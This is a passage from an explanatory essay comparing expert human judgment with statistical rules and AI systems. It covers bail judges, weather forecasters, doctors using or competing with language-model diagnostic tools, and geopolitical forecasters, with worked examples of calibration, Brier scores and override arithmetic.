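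The reply succeeds against the objections about accuracy. If most judges in a city do worse than a points table, it is odd to make only the table's developers prove their case. The reply works less well against the other objections. A widely used algorithm makes the same mistake everywhere, whereas 62 judges make many different ones, and a fixed rule is easier to game than a judge's hunches. But somebody can find such a mistake and correct most of it by changing what the algorithm predicts, as happened with the hospital software, and retraining 62 judges would be harder.

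Wang and colleagues' critique also does little to defend clinical judgment. They contrast these systems with rules that people draw up after open debate about the rules' aims, much as the Denver council did when it chose its bullet. Such rules are still mechanical prediction in Meehl's sense, and Wang and colleagues note that simple hand-scored formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning.

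### What judges do with the advice

All four critics later helped write *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which proposes judging these systems by the decisions and outcomes that follow instead of by isolated predictions. *From Arraignment to Resolution* similarly argues that studies of bail reduce a whole court case to one prediction and overlook how decisions build on one another.

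Evidence from courts suggests that an algorithm's effect on decisions depends on more than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the advice can share the blame if things go wrong, whereas they would have to answer alone for releasing someone against it.

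Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. So a judge may follow or ignore an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with the defendant's risk.

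Algorithms do not always decide better than judges. *Man and machine* describes a comparison in which the recommendations of a tool called the PSA misclassified more people than judges deciding alone, and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. This may not contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because a tool can rank defendants well and still make bad recommendations if its cutoff is too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in the cutoff by comparing everyone at the same release rate, but a court that follows the tool's recommendations adopts its cutoff as well as its ranking.

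## Weather forecasting and the effect of fast feedback

Weather forecasters know by the next day whether it rained, but a bail judge never finds out what the people he jailed would have done if released. *Feedback* here means information about how earlier judgments turned out, whether it goes to a person or is used to train a machine. Experts who get plenty of it should be harder to beat than psychologists and parole officials. Weather forecasting is also a new test, because the 136 comparisons of experts and formulas did not include it.

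### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who made good decisions quickly. After several years of working through their differences, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They gave two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

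Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs the nurses used. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

People can feel certain of their judgments even when the conditions for skilled intuition are not met. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt no less certain when making them.

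Kahneman and Klein drew on the psychologist James Shanteau's lists of occupations with good and poor experts. The good experts included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. The poor ones were stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

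In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different kinds of experts. Researchers interested in decisions had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those interested in thinking had studied experts in fields like physics. In their review *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under certain conditions.

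Researchers have tested formulas against most of the occupations on the poor list, so the formulas' record of 63 wins to 8 against experts may overstate how well they would do against a grain inspector.

This reasoning can become circular, though, because whenever experts do badly, one can say that their field was too irregular for anyone to learn. Kahneman and Klein reason in roughly this way about long-range political forecasts. It is better to measure the outcome's predictability independently of the experts, as the lens model does with Re, the accuracy of the best weighted sum. By that measure, Goldberg's personality profiles were only moderately informative, and the psychologists also failed to learn much of what could be learned from them.

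The psychologist Robin Hogarth divides learning environments into "kind" and "wicked". *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) defines a kind environment as one where feedback is accurate and timely. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in wrong answers. Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment, quoted in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game*, is a meteorologist.

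*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates a wicked environment with the story of an early 20th-century physician in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease. A formula fitted to his ward's records would have predicted that patients whose tongues he had felt were likely to get typhoid. It would have been as accurate as he was, but no more useful for deciding which patients to examine next.

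### How good were the rain forecasts?

American forecasters have published percentage chances of rain since 1955 in Hartford, Connecticut, and since 1965 across the country. A forecaster is well calibrated if her percentages match how often it rains, so that it rains on about 30% of the occasions when she says 30%. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that weather forecasters could reliably give well-calibrated probabilities.

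An experiment by the same researchers suggests how closely the skill depends on feedback. For *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975), Winkler and Murphy collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 forecasters in St. Louis over the winter of 1972–73. The forecasters estimated the average chance of rain at a single point in the metropolitan area, the share of the area that would get wet, and the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The first two kinds of forecast were "quite reliable and accurate", but the third was much too low on average.

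The first two questions have the same answer. If 20 rain gauges each have a 30% chance of getting wet, then on average 30% of them will. But the chance that at least one gets wet depends on how patchy the rain is. If it always rains on all of them or none, the chance is 30%. If each gauge gets wet independently of the others, it is

1 − 0.7²⁰ = 99.9%.

The forecasters had little practice at judging this in their ordinary work, because the Weather Service normally checked its forecasts against one official gauge. Confusion over definitions may also have contributed. In a survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36% wanted it to mean the chance of rain somewhere in the area. But the response sheets in St. Louis spelled out each definition, so the lack of feedback seems the likelier reason. Kahneman and Klein mention a similar limit,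 that forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. If it rains 22% of the time, someone who says 22% every day is perfectly calibrated and helps nobody decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score can be split to show this. Let *r* be the overall rate of rain, *p* a forecast and *o* how often it rains when the forecast is *p*. Then

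Brier score = *r*(1 − *r*) + average of (*o* − *p*)² − average of (*o* − *r*)².

The middle term is the penalty for poor calibration, and the last is the reward for telling wet days from dry ones. If it rains on 22% of days, a forecaster who says 22% every day scores 0.172. A forecaster who says 70% on a fifth of days and 10% on the rest scores 0.114 if it rains at those rates.

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim examined almost 13 million rain probabilities from 2008 to 2010. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service's forecasts for the next day averaged 20%, and it rained 22% of the time. Its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 17%. Part of the shortfall arose because the Service's website showed no figure for most small chances of rain, and the researchers counted these as zero. The privately owned Weather Channel's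 forecasts averaged 25% for the next day, and in most cases they added no skill to the government's. An earlier study found that the company artificially avoided forecasts of 50%. Forecasters can therefore have excellent feedback and still publish something other than their best estimate.

### Forecasters and their computers

These forecasters started from computer models that simulate the atmosphere using the laws of physics, and then adjusted the models' output. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, a 2014 study of the American national centre by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, measured how much the adjustments helped.

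The researchers judged forecasts of at least an inch of rain in a day by the threat score, which divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. The forecasters' next-day score had doubled in about 50 years. Much of the improvement came from better models, and from 1993 to 2012 the forecasters' yearly scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of the two main American models. Yet throughout that period the forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than both models. At the rate the American global model was improving, it would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' score at the time. The forecasters also scored 5% to 15% higher than the leading European model, and that lead had nearly doubled in five years.

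This is a much better record than the hiring managers had when they overruled their job test. As with the sales planners, the forecasters' large changes helped more than their small ones. Small changes to the automated temperature forecast improved it by about 5%, while changes of more than 8°F usually went in the right direction and improved it by about 15%.

But the forecasters' lead disappeared against the best automated product, an ensemble that combined many model runs and corrected their habitual errors. It predicted rainfall of an inch or more about as well as the forecasters did, even though it was ready an hour earlier. A corrected European ensemble predicted temperatures five to seven days ahead significantly better than the forecasters did.

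The correction for temperature is simple. Each day the computer updates its estimate of a model's error:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error.

A one-line arithmetic rule subtracts the model's estimated error from its next forecast. If a model begins to run three degrees too warm, the rule removes about half the error after 35 days. Staff also retuned the rain product about every six weeks against the rain that had fallen. The computer forecasts were therefore corrected using the same outcomes that forecasters learned from, and the arithmetic rule was enough to eliminate much of the forecasters' advantage.

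Novak and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from this. The comparison with the best products covered only two years and two kinds of weather, and it left out the help forecasters give people with decisions. Automated corrections also work less well in unusual weather, because they have few similar cases to learn from. Forecasters may be able to help in those cases, but the evidence that their large changes improve forecasts comes from changes to a weaker automated forecast than the best one available.

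### Machines trained on the weather record

The physics-based models get most of their skill from equations and learn only their corrections from past errors. More recent AI models learn nearly everything from past weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, trained on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million points around the globe, and predicts the state six hours from now. It then feeds each prediction back in until the forecast reaches ten days.

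GraphCast beat the European Centre's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, heights and lead times. It produces a forecast in less than a minute. Google DeepMind's GenCast, from 2024, gives probabilities for a range of possible outcomes, and beat the Centre's ensemble forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025 the Centre began running its own AI model every day alongside the physics-based one.

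Thirty-nine years contain about 57,000 six-hour steps. A forecaster who watched one region for 200 shifts a year, seeing one step per shift, would need about 285 years to see that many.

The AI models still depend on physics-based modeling. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, and GraphCast needs a similar combination for its starting estimate of the current atmosphere. These scores also compare AI with physics-based models, not with human forecasters. But forecasters had already lost their lead over the best corrected forecasts by 2012, so better guidance leaves them less to correct. As of 2026, the most plausible ways for them to add value are handling rare local events and faulty data, and advising people who have to act on a forecast, such as a mayor deciding whether to close schools.

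Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to be clearly better than people when the clues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, and when outcomes are so predictable that people do worse mainly because their attention lapses. In the range between, skilled people might do as well as algorithms. Weather forecasters were in that range for decades, but good feedback did not keep them there. Even in the experiment with ellipses, where people saw the right answer after every trial, a simple sum of three features was more accurate than they were.

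### Late outcomes and missing outcomes

The conditions Kahneman and Klein give for building an algorithm resemble those for training an expert. They include a reliable, measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and circumstances that don't change too fast. Experts and machines might therefore be strong and weak in the same fields.

The older evidence doesn't quite fit, because formulas did well in several fields where experts had poor feedback. This is probably because people have to see an outcome soon enough to connect it with their judgment, while a machine can be trained on any recorded outcomes, even those recorded years later and elsewhere.

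| Decision | What the expert finds out | What a machine can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | The answer, within a day or so | Decades of observations |
| Will this man break parole? | Little, and late | Records of everyone released |
| Is this defendant safe to release on bail? | Nothing about those he jailed | Records of released defendants only |
| Is this sentence just? | Other people's opinions | Earlier sentences, just or not |

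Machines should have their largest advantage over experts in cases like parole. Hodgkin's disease was another such case, since a formula fitted to survival times predicted survival better than the doctors who had rated the biopsies.

Diagnosis provides a rough test of whether fast feedback helps experts. A doctor who suspects a broken ankle often sees the X-ray the same day. In the review of 31 diagnostic studies, doctors did about as well as the rules, as one would expect if feedback matters, although the doctors could also see things the rules left out.

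Nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes bail judges worse at predicting and makes their weakness harder to prove. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the points table they overruled, but researchers could show this only because the court assigned cases almost at random. A few judges did better than the table, so some experts can beat a statistical rule despite poor feedback.

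Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. A personnel manager who rejects everyone with a low test score never learns how they would have performed. If the people he hires also get the best mentors, his choices will look better than they were. A program trained on his files also lacks outcomes for the rejected applicants and learns from the inflated results of those he hired. Adding more files of the same kind will not fix either problem.

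In sentencing, no later event shows whether the judge chose the right sentence. A machine can still learn by imitating judges or from other experts' opinions of its answers, but neither method shows whether it has become better than the experts it learned from.

A profession can improve its feedback by keeping more records. Hogarth has found that people who are bad at probability problems answer them quite accurately after watching simulated outcomes one at a time. Novak and colleagues wanted forecasters to see almost immediately how their results compared with the best automated forecast, so that they would learn when to depart from it. The same records would also help people improve the automated forecast.

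## Doctors, language models and fitted formulas in medicine

Doctors diagnosing their own patients have usually done about as well as statistical rules, while most experts do worse than such rules. But each of the rules tested against doctors answered one narrow question, such as whether a patient had a blood clot. A language model can attempt much more of a doctor's job, including deciding what to ask the patient, which tests to order and what the illness is. So far, language models have beaten doctors more easily than formulas fitted to hospital records.

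### Clinician or formula?

A language model is mechanical by Meehl's definition if its users fix the version, the instructions and any random choices. In other ways it resembles a clinician. It weighs a case as a whole, and nobody can look up how much weight it gave to a cough. It also may not have been fitted to the outcome it is predicting. Its information about blood clots comes largely from general text, much as a doctor's knowledge comes partly from books.

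Older diagnostic programs were easier to classify. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) cites programs going back to 1968 that worked through cases of kidney disease, pathology or injury step by step. They applied the rules of probability and performed at expert level, but they never spread widely, partly because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking each finding to each disease.

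Language models can make mistakes that doctors would recognise. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft describe a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3 settled too early on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. When the researchers instructed o3 to consider several explanations and look for evidence against the leading one, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A language model's test results therefore depend on its instructions as well as on the model itself.

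With the better instructions, o3 was right in 81.9% of cases, and combining several separate runs raised this to 85.5%. Repeating a points table would not help, because it gives the same answer each time. Some of o3's improvement may have come from extra tests, since diagnosis cost $7,184 per patient in the combined runs instead of $4,735. But averaging had also helped Goldberg's psychologists, probably for a similar reason, since a single opinion contains a lot of noise.

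A language model with fixed settings seems best treated as an unfitted mechanical procedure. It is as consistent as a formula, but its probabilities may not match the rates in a particular hospital.

### A diagnosis one question at a time

The largest comparison of a language model with doctors on open-ended diagnosis is a Microsoft study that *Science* published in October 2026. Many earlier tests gave a model all the facts at once and a list of answers to choose from. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, objected to this in an interview for *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026), saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

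Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive diagnostic exercises (Nori and colleagues, 2025). A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and at each turn can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the whole case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request, such as one for a named test rather than "blood work".

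The published cases don't include every test a player might order. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" for missing tests, so players could tell they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had it make up realistic results that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems with eight and decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

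Another language model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or more counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Doctors at Microsoft regraded 112 answers, half from the AI system and half from human players, and disagreed with the model's grading on five. They thought four of those five grades were too low. So few errors could not explain the large gap the study found.

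Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has a single language model play five doctors on a panel. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies. The 2026 version ran on GPT-5.

The panel did better than GPT-5 alone on a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 investigated nerve disorders and missed the cause. The panel connected the symptoms with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. In this case, a machine found facts similar to Meehl's broken leg.

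These results are for the journal cases. The costs are from 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the researchers' manuscript.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 22% | – |
| Doctors with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 as a panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 as a panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

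Most of the lead came from the language model itself. GPT-5 alone was 43 points ahead of doctors with references, and the panel added another four. The panel had a larger effect on cost, which fell by about a third. By these figures, only the version with a budget was cheaper than the doctors, although Lapid reports that the AI's investigations cost less than theirs. That version spent about $2,800 per correct diagnosis, compared with about $13,100 for the doctors with references.

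The researchers also used 325 cases from a database of emergency department visits. The abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives an accuracy of 80.3% for the AI system and 46.8% for the doctors on these cases. The "4 times" in the headline compares the AI with doctors who had no references, on the hardest cases. The ratio was 2.3 when the doctors had references, and 1.7 on the emergency cases.

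### Which doctors, and which patients

The doctors were mostly from family medicine and general internal medicine, and they worked alone. The 2025 version tested 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. Microsoft barred them from using search engines because the original cases and their answers are online. This was an obvious handicap, so the 2026 version let some doctors use textbooks and the internet. Those doctors did much better with this help, but they were still a long way behind the AI.

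The best of the 21 doctors in the 2025 study was right 41% of the time, about twice the group's average. GPT-4o, an older model without the panel, was right 49% of the time on the full set of cases, and at a lower cost than that doctor. The study is therefore evidence that AI can beat good generalists as well as average ones, but it is much weaker evidence about the best experts. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not include specialist teams. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital.

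The test cases also included no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Every patient in the journal cases had something seriously wrong, usually something unusual, and all the emergency patients were later admitted. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have a rare disease. A program that catches 8 of the 10 but also suspects the disease in 5% of the others will raise about 58 alarms, of which about 50 will be false. The same program would score 80% if it were tested only on the 10 sick patients.

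Ordering a test in the game also costs only money. A real biopsy hurts, carries risks and takes time, and a patient who is getting worse may not be able to wait for the result. Despite King's remark, the game begins with a nice summary. In one case it gave the patient's age, his fever and failing lungs, the scan findings and one abnormal blood result. A doctor had already examined him and chosen what to include.

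The contest falls outside Meehl's original question, because neither the answers nor the facts are fixed. It roughly meets his demand for equal information, since both sides start with the same summary and can ask for anything in the file. The side that asks better questions ends up with more facts, but asking good questions is part of the job. Meehl also had a rule against tuning a method to the test cases, and in 2025 Microsoft kept the 56 newest cases hidden from the developers. The AI systems did no worse on these cases, most of which were published after the models' training had ended, so memorised answers probably don't explain the scores.

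Sequential diagnosis is therefore an open domain in that neither the answers nor the inputs are fixed, though each case has a recorded answer. The AI led by 47 points, whereas the formulas in the 136 older studies led by about 10% on average. Part of the AI's lead must come from the choice of cases, because rare diseases from every branch of medicine favor wide reading. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines lose their advantage in open domains.

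### Charts and patients from real clinics

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used more ordinary cases in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026. The study compared o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, with hundreds of doctors on written cases, according to Medical Brief. It then compared the model with two doctors on 76 randomly chosen emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and both doctors gave second opinions, and graders assessed them without knowing the source of each.

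Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains that the researchers repeated the comparison at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. The model's lead was largest at triage and shrank as more information was added to the patients' charts. According to Hoodline's *Boston's new AI hotshot out-triages ER docs, study finds* (2026), the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for about 67% of patients at triage, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors.

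With 76 patients, a lead of 12 percentage points over the better doctor is about nine people, so it could be partly luck. Grove and colleagues would still have counted it as a clear win. The patients were chosen at random, which removes the main objection to the journal cases, that editors had picked them for being strange.

The doctors in this comparison read charts, as the model did. This meets Meehl's condition that both sides have the same facts better than most of the older studies did, but the comparison didn't test what a doctor learns at the bedside and doesn't write down.

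In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's diagnostic system AMIE interviewed people with urgent complaints by text before they saw a primary care doctor at a teaching clinic. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors'. AMIE had only the typed conversation to work from, without the patients' medical records.

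Ninety-eight patients completed both the conversation and the appointment, and a doctor supervised each conversation live. The doctors could read the conversation or a summary before the appointment, so they may have got some of their ideas from the AI. That makes the comparison less reliable, but if anything it favours the doctors, who had more information than the AI and still only matched it, much like Sarbin's college counsellors in 1943.

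HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. A doctor needs that list early, when a dangerous possibility may have to be ruled out at once. A model could therefore do well on a test that scores only the final diagnosis and still be a poor guide at the start of a case. Microsoft's panel may partly compensate for this by considering three possible diagnoses at a time.

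Microsoft has planned a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to its system directly. EconoTimes reports that the researchers will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent evaluations, which would avoid the main weakness of the AMIE comparison.

### Language models against fitted formulas

A formula fitted to thousands of earlier patients is usually the hardest method for a language model to beat at predicting a recorded outcome from hospital records. In 2025, Brown and colleagues reported that such formulas clearly beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models were already old by then, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

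Newer models have done much better, especially with free text. In a larger comparison, researchers tested 15 general language models, five smaller, older BERT text models, and 11 conventional methods. On clinical notes, the leading general models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, clearly beat BERT models fitted to the task, even though the general models were given no examples. On structured records, where the facts are already in coded fields, specialised models did better when they had many past patients to learn from, but the leading language models often did better when there were few.

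Some arithmetic shows why the number of past patients matters so much. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain combination of symptoms come back to hospital within a month. A table that estimates this rate from *n* earlier patients will be a little off by chance, which adds on average

0.2 × (1 − 0.2) / *n* = 0.16 / *n*

to its Brier score. A language model that has seen none of these patients might say 25% because of what it has absorbed from medical writing. Being five points off adds 0.05², or 0.0025. The two methods are equally good when *n* is 64. With fewer earlier patients the language model is better, and with more the table is.

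| Language model's error | Earlier patients the table needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 2 points | 400 |

These numbers are for one group of patients, and a hospital might need rates for hundreds of groups. A regression needs fewer patients than a table of rates, because it uses each patient to estimate several weights at once. As language models improve, fitted formulas need more data to stay ahead. But a big hospital has that data, and a language model won't learn from general medical text that the hospital's patients return unusually often.

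Dawes's equal weights also beat the fitted formula only when past cases were scarce. A language model given no examples is similar in that it can identify fairly well which facts matter and in which direction, but it has not learned the local rates.

The larger language models probably did better on clinical notes for a different reason. A BERT model has to learn from past cases both how to interpret the notes and how much each finding counts, while a larger model can already interpret them. If so, a hospital might do best by having a language model turn the notes into coded facts and a fitted formula combine them. Wittman's scale divided the work in the same way, except that psychiatrists supplied the impressions. Leading open-source models did at least as well as proprietary ones, so a hospital could try this without sending its notes to an outside company.

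This contest is closer to what Meehl had in mind than any other recent one in medicine. The outcome is set, the file is fixed, and both sides can use the same facts. His rule against tuning is harder to apply, because it is hard to be sure what was in a language model's training text. The results also qualify the claim that formulas beat judgment. On coded records with plenty of data, the fitted formula still beats broad general knowledge, even a language model's.

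### Doctors working with a machine

Many hospitals would like to give the machine's answer to a doctor and let the doctor decide. Whether this beats using the machine alone depends on the cases in which the doctor overrules it. If the machine alone is right in a share *m* of cases and the doctor overrules it in a share *v*, the pair's accuracy is

*m* + *v*(*g* − *h*),

where *g* is how often the doctor is right in the overruled cases and *h* is how often the machine would have been. For a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so this gives the same break-even point of one half as in hiring. In open-ended diagnosis both can be wrong. A doctor may be quite right to distrust the machine's answer and still gain nothing, because the doctor's own answer is wrong too.

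When a doctor can overrule an accurate machine, the possible loss in accuracy is much larger than the possible gain, because the machine makes few mistakes for the doctor to correct. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time and the doctor overrules it in 30% of cases. If the doctor is right in 15% of those cases and the machine would have been right in 70%, their combined accuracy falls to 63.5%. If the doctor overrules it in only 5% of cases, and is right in 60% of those when the machine would have been right in 20%, accuracy rises to 82%.

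Experiments in many fields are consistent with this. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 of them in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. If language models are now better than most generalists at diagnosis, many doctors who work with them will probably make the models' answers worse.

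Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested how much such a tool helps doctors in practice. They gave complex rheumatology cases to 82 doctors at seven hospitals in two countries. After the doctors made a first attempt, one group could consult Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic tool built on a language model, and the other used conventional search tools.

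| | With the AI tool | With conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before getting help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct after getting help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, and the AI group took less than half as long. The groups did not differ significantly in confidence, quality of reasoning or how often the right answer was among their top three, though doctors with the AI tool rated its help more highly. With 82 doctors, the trial could have missed a modest difference in accuracy, but it found no sign of one.

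Yesil Science argues that the time saved is a danger because doctors will now make confident mistakes faster. That seems too harsh, since the error rate per patient was about the same and saving nearly two minutes on each case is useful if the doctor uses the time well. The researchers' concern that some doctors were overconfident and relied too much on the tool is more serious.

The gains are close to those in Microsoft's study, where references raised doctors' scores from 22% to 36%. Looking things up seems to raise a doctor's score on hard cases by about 12 to 14 points, and in ALLIANCE search engines and language models helped about equally. But Microsoft's system scored around 80% when it investigated a case itself. A doctor who spends a minute and a half asking a tool a few questions uses only part of its ability, because the doctor still decides which facts it receives.

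The trial meets some of Meehl's conditions, since the correct diagnosis was known and both groups had the same cases, but the list of possible answers was open. Because the trial compared two groups of doctors, its main result does not show whether the software alone would have done better than either. If the tool was right in 80% of these cases, the doctors failed to use a lot of good advice, but if it was right in a third of them, they could have followed it every time and scored about the same. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a record of what the tool suggested in each case and whether the doctor accepted it.

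## Forecasting world events and persuading people

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the critics of predictive optimisation, predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting an election differs from diagnosing a patient because the result depends partly on things that have not happened yet, whereas a doctor is looking for something that is already true.

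### The limit set by chance

Both predictions come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines far outdo people at chess because people calculate slowly, but that few real tasks depend so heavily on a human weakness. They think that in many other tasks, much of the error is irreducible and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

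Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "meaningfully," and they say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster will average a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who is five percentage points off will average 0.2125, and one who is ten points off will average 0.22. If trained forecasters are usually within five points, AI can improve on their average score by at most 0.0025, which hardly anybody would notice.

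However, the limit also depends on what a forecaster could find out. Suppose 100 elections all look like toss-ups, so the best possible score seems to be 0.25. If a forecaster could learn from local newspapers that the challenger has an 80% chance in half of them and a 20% chance in the rest, they could score 0.16. Forecasters are near the limit only if they have found most of the useful facts and weigh them well. Machines may have an advantage in finding those facts. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that its system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board to answer one question (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

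### From pundits to superforecasters

Older research found that political experts forecast poorly. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that they were barely more accurate than guesswork. He found no area in which they clearly beat crude rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

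Those experts were not near the limit, since a crude rule did better. Tetlock's later work was more favorable to human judgment. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency for the American intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether navies would clash in the South China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, relied on volunteers and won every year. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it won. Training made the volunteers 6% to 11% more accurate. Those who discussed the questions online in groups of about 10 to 15 beat those who worked alone. Each year the project also put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

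Reducing noise accounted for more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and selection. Noise had also made Goldberg's psychologists less accurate. The forecasters also got prompt scores on their predictions, as weather forecasters do but most political commentators don't.

Mellers and colleagues placed this work in the debate that Meehl started, and called geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly" field. A psychiatrist can fit a formula to thousands of patients, but there was only one Syrian civil war, and earlier civil wars were not much like it. The questions have fixed answers and recorded outcomes, so geopolitical forecasting is an open domain only because it lacks coded inputs. Without those inputs, formulas could not compete on most of the questions. In 2023, they doubted that people would soon hand control to algorithms, and did not think people should.

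### Ten professionals against the bots

Language models can read the news, so they don't need coded inputs. Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has compared them with ten of its professional forecasters, known as Pros. The AI entrants are programs called bots, which typically gather news about a question and prompt one or more language models for a probability. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

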